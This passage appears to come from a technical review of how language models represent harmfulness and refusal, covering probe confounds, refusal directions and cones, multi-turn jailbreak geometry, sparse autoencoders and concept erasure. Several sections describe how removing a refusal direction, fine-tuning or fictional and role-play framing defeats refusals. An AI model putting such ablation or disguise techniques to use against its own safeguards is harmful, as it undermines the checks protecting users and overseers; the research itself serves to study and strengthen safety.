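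In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%.

The probe's direction can be modeled as g + d, where g represents harm, d represents wording, and the two are at right angles. If the average harmless prompt is at the origin, a cleaned prompt is at d and a harmful one is at g + d. Their scores are |d|² and |g|² + |d|². A threshold halfway between the harmless and harmful scores flags the cleaned prompt only if |d|² is greater than |g|². For a mean-difference probe, flagging most cleaned prompts would therefore mean that wording made up more than half of the direction's squared length. The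 experiment used a different type of classifier, so this is only a rough guide.

Wang and colleagues' probes seem to have relied on surface patterns more because of the training data than because of probing itself, although the paper concludes that such reliance is inherent to probing. A classifier that counted only words and pairs of words was 84% to 100% accurate on prompts from the training sources, so probes could classify most of them correctly from wording alone. When the researchers asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on every dataset. The models could therefore recognise harm in these prompts, but the probes had not isolated that ability.

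Maruyama and Pace reran their comparison with prompts that a language model had reworded. At early checkpoints, this lowered the AUROC for some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network. Punctuation may explain this, because only the instructions for rewording harmful prompts required keeping the original mix of punctuation.

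The study then used AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as the harmful examples and Wang's cleaned versions as the harmless ones, so that both had the same structure. With these examples, AUROC was near chance for the untrained network and rose during training. This is the study's clearest evidence that detection came to depend on something the model had learned. When the paraphrased versions replaced the cleaned ones, scores were again high early in training.

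Sometimes the final token alone accounts for nearly everything a direction measures. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, computed a harm direction for each of 75 pretraining runs of a small model. They used the mean difference at the last token of each instruction and projected jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, onto it. They then grouped the prompts by final token and calculated

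η² = (variance between the groups' average projections) / (total variance of the projections)

In 71 of the 75 runs, η² was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the final token alone predicted a prompt's "harmfulness" almost exactly. In the other four, η² was between 0.03 and 0.05, and what the direction measured in those runs is unknown.

One possible reason is how the instructions used to fit these directions end. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In Llorente-Saguer's data, by contrast, the harmful prompts were the ones that ended in full stops. A direction fitted to one of these datasets might therefore rank prompts in the wrong order on the other.

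When Chang and colleagues removed the final token's effect, the projections still correlated at about 0.74 between most pairs of models trained on the same data. The direction therefore measured something else that was consistent between models, but this accounted for at most 3% of the variance in the 71 runs.

### Which tokens and which layer

Even with the same prompts and the same layer, the harm direction depends on how a researcher summarises the activations across a prompt's tokens. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods in four small chat models. One used the activation at the last token of the chat format, and the other, max pooling, took the largest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens. The two directions were on average 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.30), although each had an AUROC of 0.99 on activations summarised by its own method.

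Each direction also detected harm in the other kind of activation, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. If activations varied equally in every direction, a 73-degree angle between the two directions would have reduced an AUROC of 0.99 to about 0.76. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two directions can both detect harm well and still have a large angle between them.

Removing the last-token direction lowered the AUROC of a newly fitted direction by 0.19 to 0.40 on last-token activations, but changed it by at most 0.02 on max-pooled ones. A second direction that still detects harm after the first is removed may therefore reflect a different way of summarising tokens rather than a different kind of harm. For the same reason, angles between directions are hard to compare between a study that trains probes on every token and one that uses only the last.

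The direction also changes from layer to layer. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed a self-harm direction at every layer of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They compared social media posts about self-harm with other posts from the same two datasets. Directions in neighbouring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, while directions in the first third of a network had average cosines of 0.14 to 0.38 with those in the last third.

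Some of the direction seems to persist across layers, however. In Qwen3-0.6B, the directions at neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.89 on one dataset. If each layer had turned the direction independently, the cosine would have fallen to around 0.12 after about 19 layers, the typical distance between the first and last thirds, but it was 0.29. Sampling error could explain part of this excess, since every layer's direction comes from the same posts and the residual stream carries earlier content forward.

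The best layer for detection also depended on the method. In Llama 3.2 3B, on one dataset, the average representations of self-harm posts and other posts were farthest apart relative to their spread at layer 14, but a trained probe did best at layer 27. If a researcher chose the best layer separately for each kind of harm, two kinds could appear unrelated only because their directions came from different layers. Maruyama and Pace avoided this by using layer 15 for every category. However, they chose that layer because general harm was easiest to detect there, which may favour categories whose directions are close to the general one.

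### Languages and conversations

If harmfulness is a general concept, its direction should work in more than one language. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it does. Aziz and colleagues found that a single direction from ten well-resourced languages separated harmful from harmless prompts in all 23 languages they tested. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that the harm subspaces of other languages (each the set of all combinations of a few directions) were far from the English one. The smallest angle between a language's subspace and the English one was 40 to 65 degrees for well-resourced languages and 85 to 90 degrees for those with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu.

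Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ. Aziz and colleagues tested whether one direction still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones in another language, while Ifebi and colleagues measured the angle between directions fitted separately in each language. Directions 60 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.5, which can still leave plenty of separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer's two directions were even farther apart, and both worked.

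Ifebi and colleagues also built their subspaces from the weights of trained probes, which can change a lot from one sample to the next. It is hard to judge how much of the 40 to 65 degrees comes from language without knowing the angle between two probes trained on different samples in the same language. The subspaces combined probes for only two broad labels, "all" and "unknown", so they give little evidence about whether violence and fraud are related in the same way in each language.

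The two studies also used different kinds of prompts. For each of 385 AdvBench prompts, Ifebi and colleagues had a language model write a harmless counterpart with the same structure and length, and people checked the results. Aziz and colleagues used separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts, so differences in topic and phrasing may have helped their direction separate the two sets in every language. This could be one reason Aziz and colleagues found harm easy to detect in most low-resource languages, while the probes Ifebi and colleagues trained on Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in late layers.

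The results are more consistent on what languages share. In a separate analysis, Ifebi and colleagues found that the main English refusal direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in many other languages, though barely at all in the lowest-resource ones. They had partly fitted the direction to the other languages, which favours this result. Aziz and colleagues found that scores were lower in low-resource languages, but that one or two labelled examples of each class were often enough to adjust the threshold. On their main dataset, a classifier using ten directions was generally better than one using a single direction. On two other safety datasets, after calibration with one example, the single direction did best for Qwen and Gemma, and the ten directions did best for Llama. The evidence fits reasonably well with a shared component plus parts specific to each language, at least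 in languages the model handles well.

The direction is less stable across types of conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three automated methods that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. For each method, they found a direction by comparing harmful conversations with harmless ones at the final turn. The three directions had low to moderate cosine similarity and only partly transferred between methods. Separation between harmful and harmless conversations improved as the conversations went on and usually weakened when the researchers removed the earlier turns. Each method has its own style, so the directions could differ without reflecting different concepts of harm. If fraud prompts came from one type of conversation and violence prompts from another, the conversation type alone could make their vectors differ.

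### Controls for a test of hierarchy

To test whether a model represents fraud and theft similarly, a researcher would need a separate set of harmless prompts for each category, matched to the harmful ones in topic, length, grammatical form and final token. Swapping a few words to make a harmful prompt harmless is not enough, because a probe can learn to detect alarming words instead of harmfulness. Wang's probes flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain such words. Some harmless prompts should therefore include alarming words, and some harmful ones should avoid them. Each category should also draw on more than one source, and every source should supply both harmful and harmless prompts.

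The next step would be to run the same prompts through a randomly initialised copy of the model. If fraud and theft are closer to each other than to assault in that copy, only a larger difference in the trained model is evidence that the model learned the grouping. If the matched harmless questions about banking and shop security resemble each other in the trained model as strongly as the questions about fraud and theft do, the group may reflect the topic of money and property rather than harm.

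Sampling error needs its own correction. Suppose cⱼₖ is the measured cosine between the vectors for categories j and k, and ρⱼ is the cosine between two independent estimates of category j's vector, each from as many prompts as the original. The cosine without sampling error is then approximately

cⱼₖ / √(ρⱼρₖ)

If the measured cosine is 0.6 and ρⱼ and ρₖ are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected cosine is 0.71. Spearman introduced this correction, and Chang and colleagues apply it to correlations between models. Without it, a category could look like an outlier only because its estimates are noisy.

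Researchers should fit the directions for all categories at the same layer and token position, using the same method. They can then repeat the analysis at other layers and positions and compare the tables of cosine similarities between categories. The directions may change from layer to layer, but if the hierarchy is robust, the fraud direction should stay closer to the theft direction than to the assault direction.

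Comparing prompts in different languages can rule out shared words as an explanation. English questions about fraud and Chinese questions about theft have almost no tokens in common, especially without punctuation. Suppose a researcher computes a fraud vector from matched English prompts, and theft and assault vectors from matched Chinese prompts. In an untrained network, the fraud vector should be nearly at right angles to the other two. If it were clearly closer to the theft vector than to the assault vector in the trained model, overlapping vocabulary could not be the reason.

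## Refusal as a separate signal with several directions

Chat models refuse most requests they recognise as harmful, so a signal for harm and a signal for refusal usually appear together. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. Some readers took this finding about refusal to be about harmfulness. One forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, started from the idea that the result implied harmfulness was a linear feature, then tested that idea on nine models.

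This reading is natural because Arditi and colleagues computed their direction by subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Suppose a request's activation is

x = m + h u + r v

Here h is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not, and r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The vector u is what harm adds to the activation, and v is what refusal adds. Activations average m + u + v for refused harmful requests and m for answered harmless ones, so the difference is u + v. Adding more prompts from these two groups cannot separate u from v, just as Shah's probes could not separate harm from the difference between CatQA and Alpaca. To separate u from v, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers, where activations average m + u, or harmless ones that it refuses, where they average m + v.

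### Harm first, refusal afterwards

Zhao, Huang and colleagues collected all four groups for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which covers chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the format tokens that end the user's turn. At each position, they used the refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones as reference groups and checked which group the other requests were closer to.

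| Position | Answered harmful requests are closer to | Refused harmless requests are closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
| Last token of the prompt | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

Among the token positions that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model's representations of requests cluster by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction. A few tokens later, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse or comply.

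In the equation above, an answered harmful request is a distance |v| from the refused harmful ones and |u| from the answered harmless ones. The test therefore shows which of u and v is longer at each position. It doesn't show that information about harm has disappeared by the end of the prompt, or that information about refusal is missing earlier.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The cosine between them was only around 0.1 in Llama 2, but this isn't strong evidence for two concepts, because the directions come from different positions. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions had a cosine of just 0.30, even though they differed only in how he summarised the tokens. Ordinary steering also doesn't distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, since adding either one makes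 the models refuse harmless requests.

### The reply-inversion task

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues placed each request in a statement such as "User wants to make a cake" and asked the model whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, if the request could cause harm, and "No", which sounds like a refusal, if it couldn't.

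| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request makes the model answer "Certainly", meaning that baking a cake could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No". The bomb request gives stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction there changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction carried a judgement of harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

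When Zhao and colleagues summarised the work on a forum, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as refusing to answer it, and that a model that refused would decline to say whether cakes are harmful. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely, and that it is unclear whether models represent the idea of declining at all. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", a model steered towards refusal sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes answers something like "No".

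This objection weakens the conclusions about refusal more than the claim about harmfulness. The harmfulness direction pushes the model towards "Certainly" here and towards refusal in ordinary conversation, so it can't simply be making one set of words more likely. Neutral answers, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would test the refusal direction more fairly. If that direction carried no judgement of harm, it should not change which letter the model chooses.

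Zhao and colleagues also found that much of the harm signal remains after fine-tuning that removes refusal, and under some prompts that bypass it. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions and proposes fine-tuning that links them more closely.

### Which of the two signals varies by category

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Violence and fraud could therefore have quite different harm vectors even if the model refuses both in much the same way. A study might then find a single direction if it measures activations after the format tokens, but several if it measures them a few tokens earlier.

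But the positions differ in another way that could produce the same result. The prompt's last token is the same for every request, while the instruction's last token might be "bomb", "card" or a full stop. Chang and colleagues found that in most of their small models, the instruction's last token almost entirely determined a request's projection onto the harm direction. If fraud questions tend to end in different words from violence questions, their harmfulness directions will differ more than their refusal directions, even if the model's concept of harm is the same for both. Researchers could check this by ending every instruction with the same neutral phrase.

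### Cones of refusal directions

Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from harm but still described refusal with one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for additional refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used optimisation, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing how it handles harmless ones.

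They also searched for whole regions in which every direction has these properties, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions consists of all the vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the basis vectors b have length one and are at right angles, and the weights λ are zero or positive, but not all zero. With basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues ruled out negative weights because subtracting one refusal direction could cancel the effect of adding another.

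"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the 256 directions sampled from each cone had little effect, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen models. The paper suggests that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since activations have 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one.

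A model could have a five-dimensional refusal cone even if only one direction determines whether it refuses. Suppose the model refuses whenever an activation's projection onto a direction w is high enough. Adding any direction that has a positive cosine with w then pushes the model towards refusal. If w lies in the middle of a five-dimensional cone, its cosine with each basis vector is 1/√5, or 0.45, and its cosine with every other direction in the cone is higher. A single direction could therefore explain why adding any direction in the cone causes refusal, and why cones with more dimensions work less well, since the lowest cosine is 0.71 in two dimensions but 0.45 in five.

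The removal results are harder to explain this way, because if the refusal signal lay entirely along w, removing one basis vector of a five-dimensional cone would take away only a fifth of it. These results are therefore better evidence that refusal involves several dimensions, though they don't show what each dimension represents.

### Right angles and independence

If two directions are at right angles, removing one from an activation doesn't change the projection onto the other. For directions r and v with r · v = 0,

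r · (x − (x · v) v) = r · x

This holds only at the layer where the direction is removed. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and v and r are the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Removing v gives (0, 1), so the projection onto r is still 1. If the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, the original activation becomes (2, 2), but the altered one stays at (0, 1). Removing v has therefore reduced the projection onto r at that layer from 2 to 1.

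Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B at right angles to the mean-difference direction. They then removed each direction in turn while tracking the other. In the later layers, removing either one weakened the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x₋ᵥ be the activation at a given layer when the model runs with v removed at that layer and all earlier ones, and define x₋ᵣ in the same way. The directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

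cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

In other words, removing either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears anywhere later in the network.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that nearly met this condition, both with one another and with the mean difference. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, but each further direction they found had a weaker effect. Removing several together affected Gemma 2 2B more than removing one, while combining mean-difference directions from different layers did not increase the effect. This is good evidence that the directions are not just copies of one signal. However, the search penalised changes only at the last token, so the directions could still influence each other through other tokens. It also used the same target responses for every direction, which the researchers note may have kept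 it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

The same caution applies to kinds of harm. If the vectors for violence and privacy violations are at right angles in layer 15, a later layer could still combine them into a general representation of harm. Two vectors that overlap in one layer may also be used in different computations later.

### What safety fine-tuning changes

Another way to find the parts of refusal is to see what changes when a model learns to refuse more. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests that people had disguised, for example as fiction or role-play. The average harmfulness score of its responses to such prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, the researchers then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it:

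x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had no effect, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. The matrix W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the original activation. If the change depended only on the activation's projection onto one direction, W − I would have a single nonzero singular value. Pan and colleagues measured the effective rank of W − I, as Shah and colleagues did for their probes.

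When the model learned from example responses, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20, and returned to 1 at the last layer. When it was trained on pairs of better and worse responses instead, the effective rank kept rising to the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that these pairs lead to more varied outputs. Refusal may therefore not always have one dominant direction at the end of the network.

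In the later layers, the largest component of the change, which they call the dominant direction, predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as a probe did. To interpret the smaller components, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the strength of a direction and works backwards through the network, dividing that amount among the inputs at each step while keeping the total constant. It shows which words activate a direction and how much an earlier direction contributes to a later one. The table gives their results for four directions in a middle layer on an example prompt they wrote.

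| Direction | Words that activate it most | Relevance to the later dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | parts of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The largest direction responds mainly to the harmful subject, and the others respond to ways of disguising it. Fictional framing works against refusal even after training, while mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play prompts, slightly favour it. Pan and colleagues also removed the sixth direction while the model ran, and the model stopped refusing one type of disguised request but still refused others. Removing the later dominant direction ended all the refusals the model had learned. The sixth direction therefore seems to supply one reason for refusing, and the dominant direction to combine many.

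The smaller directions, however, concern how a request is phrased rather than what kind of harm it involves. A question about fraud could be disguised in any of the same ways as one about violence. The method also finds only what fine-tuning changed, so if Llama could already tell fraud from violence, that ability would not appear in W − I. The result supports the idea that refusal depends on several inputs, but it provides little evidence about whether harmfulness itself has a general component.

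### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 groups of prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some were about crime, hate speech or unqualified professional advice. Others asked for something the model couldn't do, such as transcribing a recording, or left out information that it needed. Each was a mean difference between 32 declined prompts and 32 answered ones. These are some of the cosines in Gemma-2-9B:

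| | Hate speech | Advice | Beyond the model's abilities | Incomplete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Advice | | | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | | | | 0.63 |

Cosines between the 11 directions were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, so most of the variation is between harm and other reasons for declining. The directions for crime and hate speech are nearly parallel, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions vary little between kinds of harm. The small difference between these two directions is still larger than estimation noise, since repeated estimates for either category had cosines of about 0.99.

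Part of the overlap probably comes from the datasets. Ten of the 11 directions used harmless prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix, but only one of those ten also took its declined prompts from there. That direction had an average cosine of 0.24 with the four directions for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The XSTest direction, which also took both sets of prompts from one source, averaged 0.12 with the same four. The other five safety directions compared prompts from different sources, and their averages were between 0.43 and 0.64. The difference between sources may have raised these cosines, as it may have done for Shah's probes. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions had a cosine of 0.63 with each other although they shared no prompts, which is better evidence of a component common to refusals of harmful requests.

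Joad and colleagues also compared the four groups of requests that Zhao and colleagues used: harmful and harmless requests, each either refused or answered. If refusal added the same vector to every activation, subtracting the activations for answered requests from those for refused ones would give that vector for both harmful and harmless requests. In Gemma, the two differences had a cosine similarity of only about 0.28, or 0.34 after correcting for sampling error. Refusing a harmless request therefore looks quite different in Gemma's activations from refusing a harmful one.

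This also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the prompt, refused harmless requests were closer to refused harmful ones than to answered harmless ones. In Gemma, the vector from answered harmless to refused harmless requests had a cosine of about 0.10 with the vector from answered harmless to refused harmful requests. With a cosine that low, the first vector would have to be more than five times as long as the second for refused harmless requests to be closer to the refused harmful ones. The studies used different models and prompts, and refused harmless requests are scarce, so requests may not group by whether the model refuses them in every model.

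### Similar effects from different directions

Joad and colleagues found that steering strongly with these directions had nearly the same effects. On a test set where Gemma originally refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, each direction raised both refusal rates to around 90% or more. Results in Llama and Qwen were mostly similar, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which raised the two rates only to 65% and 70% in Llama and left both at about half in Qwen.

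Two directions that both make a model refuse everything will look identical, so near-total refusal is a poor test for differences between them. At 30% of the strength that causes near-total refusal, Gemma refused 38% to 40% of harmless prompts with the four directions for requests that are incomplete or beyond its abilities, and 56% to 82% with the others. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strength, though they have a similar shape.

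The directions also changed how the models refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for incomplete requests replied that it couldn't understand the question. With the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI without feelings or the ability to act in the world. The link between direction and wording was not equally strong in every model. With the second direction, all of Gemma's refusals cited the model's nature or abilities, but safety was the most common reason for refusing in Llama (48% of refusals) and Qwen (64%).

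The subject of the prompts doesn't seem to explain these differences. Each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and the most common, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of prompts. Joad and colleagues also rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping the subject the same, and recomputed the direction. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. But two of the six types of rewrite produced no shift towards the intended kind of refusal.

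When Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma refused at most 15% of the prompts it had previously refused in each safety group. In the groups with incomplete requests or requests beyond its abilities, it still refused 34% to 45%. Some refusals therefore don't depend on the safety direction.

Joad and colleagues infer a common core partly from a direction that combines all 11 kinds, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears. Removing directions drawn evenly from all 11 kinds stopped 35% to 46% of refusals on average. In Llama the average was 38%, about the same as for the best single kind. Their main results report that removing the combined direction stopped 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models, but their detailed results give those figures for directions based on other selections of prompts.

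### Sparse autoencoders

Joad and colleagues looked for the parts that make up these directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ + c

The vectors d are the same for every activation, c is a constant, and the weights z depend on the activation. Training keeps the sum close to x while making most of the weights zero. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, or latent, and it "fires" when its weight is above zero. The activation for a question about an investment scam might be 3 times a feature for money plus 2 times a feature for deception, with all other weights at zero. People can try to describe a feature by looking at which texts make it fire.

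For Gemma, the dictionary had 16,384 features. To find those related to a given kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues scored each feature by the share of refused harmful prompts on which it fired minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it fired. Steering with the average of the ten highest-scoring features raised refusals by about the same amount as before, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

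Joad and colleagues then listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each of the 11 kinds. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. They describe these as a shared core, with a tail of features that appear in only one or a few lists.

This core may be smaller than it appears. A feature that never fires at the chosen token scores zero for every kind of refusal. If fewer than 1,000 features had positive scores, features with a score of zero would fill the rest of each list, and any fixed rule for breaking ties would add the same ones to all 11 lists. Counting only features above a minimum score would avoid this problem.

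Several of the highest-scoring features recurred across kinds of refusal, including ones that GPT-4 labelled as requests for harmful content and for disinformation. Others appeared only for particular kinds, such as requests for instructions on committing crimes or for unsupported translations. This resembles a general component alongside specific ones, but the labels are not very stable. GPT-4 described one feature as requests with missing input when given examples from all the datasets, and as requests for malware and doxxing when given only those about crime. The feature may respond to something these requests have in common, or GPT-4 may have described the examples instead of the feature.

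The features come from just before the model's response, where one would expect the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis at the last instruction token, which would help separate features that detect harm from those that lead to a refusal.

### How many causes can produce one decision

Many internal causes can look like a single control over refusal because a model either refuses or doesn't. Suppose a model refuses when its activation's projection onto a decision direction w is above 5, and a harmless request projects to 2. Adding a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to w raises the projection by 0.6 for each unit of strength, so the model refuses once the strength passes 5. With a cosine of 0.3, the strength has to pass 10. At a strength of 7, only the first direction causes a refusal, but at 20 both do, and their refusal rates look identical. Joad and colleagues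 found roughly this pattern at moderate and high strength.

Separate signals can still contribute to the decision to refuse. A request about fraud might raise the projection onto the refusal direction through a harm signal, a request to transcribe a recording through a signal that the model can't process audio, and a half-finished question through a signal that something is missing. Removing the harm signal would stop the first refusal and leave the others. The refusal rate reflects only the signals' combined effect, although the model may use the individual signals to choose its words.

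In the factor models described earlier, a general factor affects many scores and makes them correlate. The refusal decision instead adds many signals into one total, and those signals don't have to correlate. For example, the vectors for violence and privacy violations could be at right angles, with w halfway between them. Each would then have a cosine of 0.71 with w, and adding either would push the model towards refusal, even though the two kinds of harm shared no direction before the decision.

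The fact that many harm directions cause refusal is therefore weak evidence of a general harmfulness direction. A variation on reply inversion could be more informative. Researchers could add a violence vector to a harmless request and ask the model, in separate trials, whether the request could injure someone, whether it could cheat someone, and whether it could cause any harm. The vector should affect the first two answers about equally if it represented only general harmfulness, and should leave the answer about cheating unchanged if it represented only violence.

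## Removing the shared harm component and testing what remains

A vector for violent requests includes whatever violence has in common with fraud and other harms, so steering with the whole vector can't show what the part specific to violence does. Researchers can isolate that part by subtracting the vector's component along a general harm direction. They can also edit the activations so that a classifier can no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is called concept erasure, and most of its methods come from attempts to stop classifiers from using a person's gender or race.

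### Removing one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced an early erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, in *Null It Out*. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Ablate the classifier's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the results and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

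When Shah and colleagues trained a second round of harm probes, they were in effect repeating the procedure once.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to vectors for words associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. By the same reasoning, the number of rounds needed to erase harmfulness would show how many directions it spans.

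But the number of rounds also depends on how the classifiers work. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the mean difference between the two groups of words. This single projection worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds did, and it disturbed the other relations between words less. In the toy model from the first section, removing the probe's direction leaves some of the mean difference. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension, so the procedure would use two directions to erase a difference that lies along one line.

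### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) developed least-squares concept erasure (*LEACE*), which guarantees that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss after erasure than a predictor that gives every prompt the same answer. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used to train logistic regression. They call this property linear guardedness and prove that it holds exactly when every class has the same average activation.

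One half of the proof shows that, with a convex loss, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor if harmful and harmless prompts have the same average representation. A linear classifier's average output on each class equals its output at that class's average representation, so the two average outputs are equal. Replacing every output with this shared average gives a constant predictor, and because the loss is convex, the replacement can't increase the expected loss.

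Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. For two classes, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ [w · (x − μ)] / (w · δ)

where δ is the mean difference, μ is the average of all activations, and w is the direction of the least-squares probe. In the terms introduced earlier, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

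In the toy model, δ is (3, 4), w is (0.75, 4) and μ is (2.5, 3) if the classes are equally common. The activation (3, 2) becomes about (3.6, 2.8), and both class averages move to (2.5, 3). The mean squared change over all activations is 7.6, compared with 8.3 for ordinary ablation along δ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablation with a steering vector is the same as LEACE if activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions, so ordinary ablation usually changes them more than necessary.

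LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than nullspace projection. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and a classifier could still recover some of the information.

The guarantee is about loss, so a direction can still rank prompts better than chance after erasure. Suppose every harmless prompt projects to 0 on some direction, while two thirds of harmful prompts project to −1 and the rest to 2. Both groups average 0, but a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one only a third of the time, so reversing the direction gives an AUROC of 0.67. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and add that a logistic probe fitted to the optimum on the erased data gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly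 0.5.

### What erasure can leave behind

A non-linear classifier may still detect the concept. If harmful prompts project to 3 or −3 equally often and harmless ones to 0, LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the projection separates the two groups perfectly. After the 35 rounds of nullspace projection, a small neural network still identified a word's gender association 85.0% of the time. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier methods designed to resist non-linear classifiers also left some of the attribute recoverable. Their method, which reduces a measure of non-linear dependence step by step, preserved more useful information in more capable models, whose representations seem to separate concepts better.

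The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they could use information that a linear probe can't. Even a linear classifier can sometimes leak an erased concept through its predictions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that a classifier with two possible answers can't leak the concept under certain assumptions, but one with more answers can reveal it completely. The two-answer result doesn't cover a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens.

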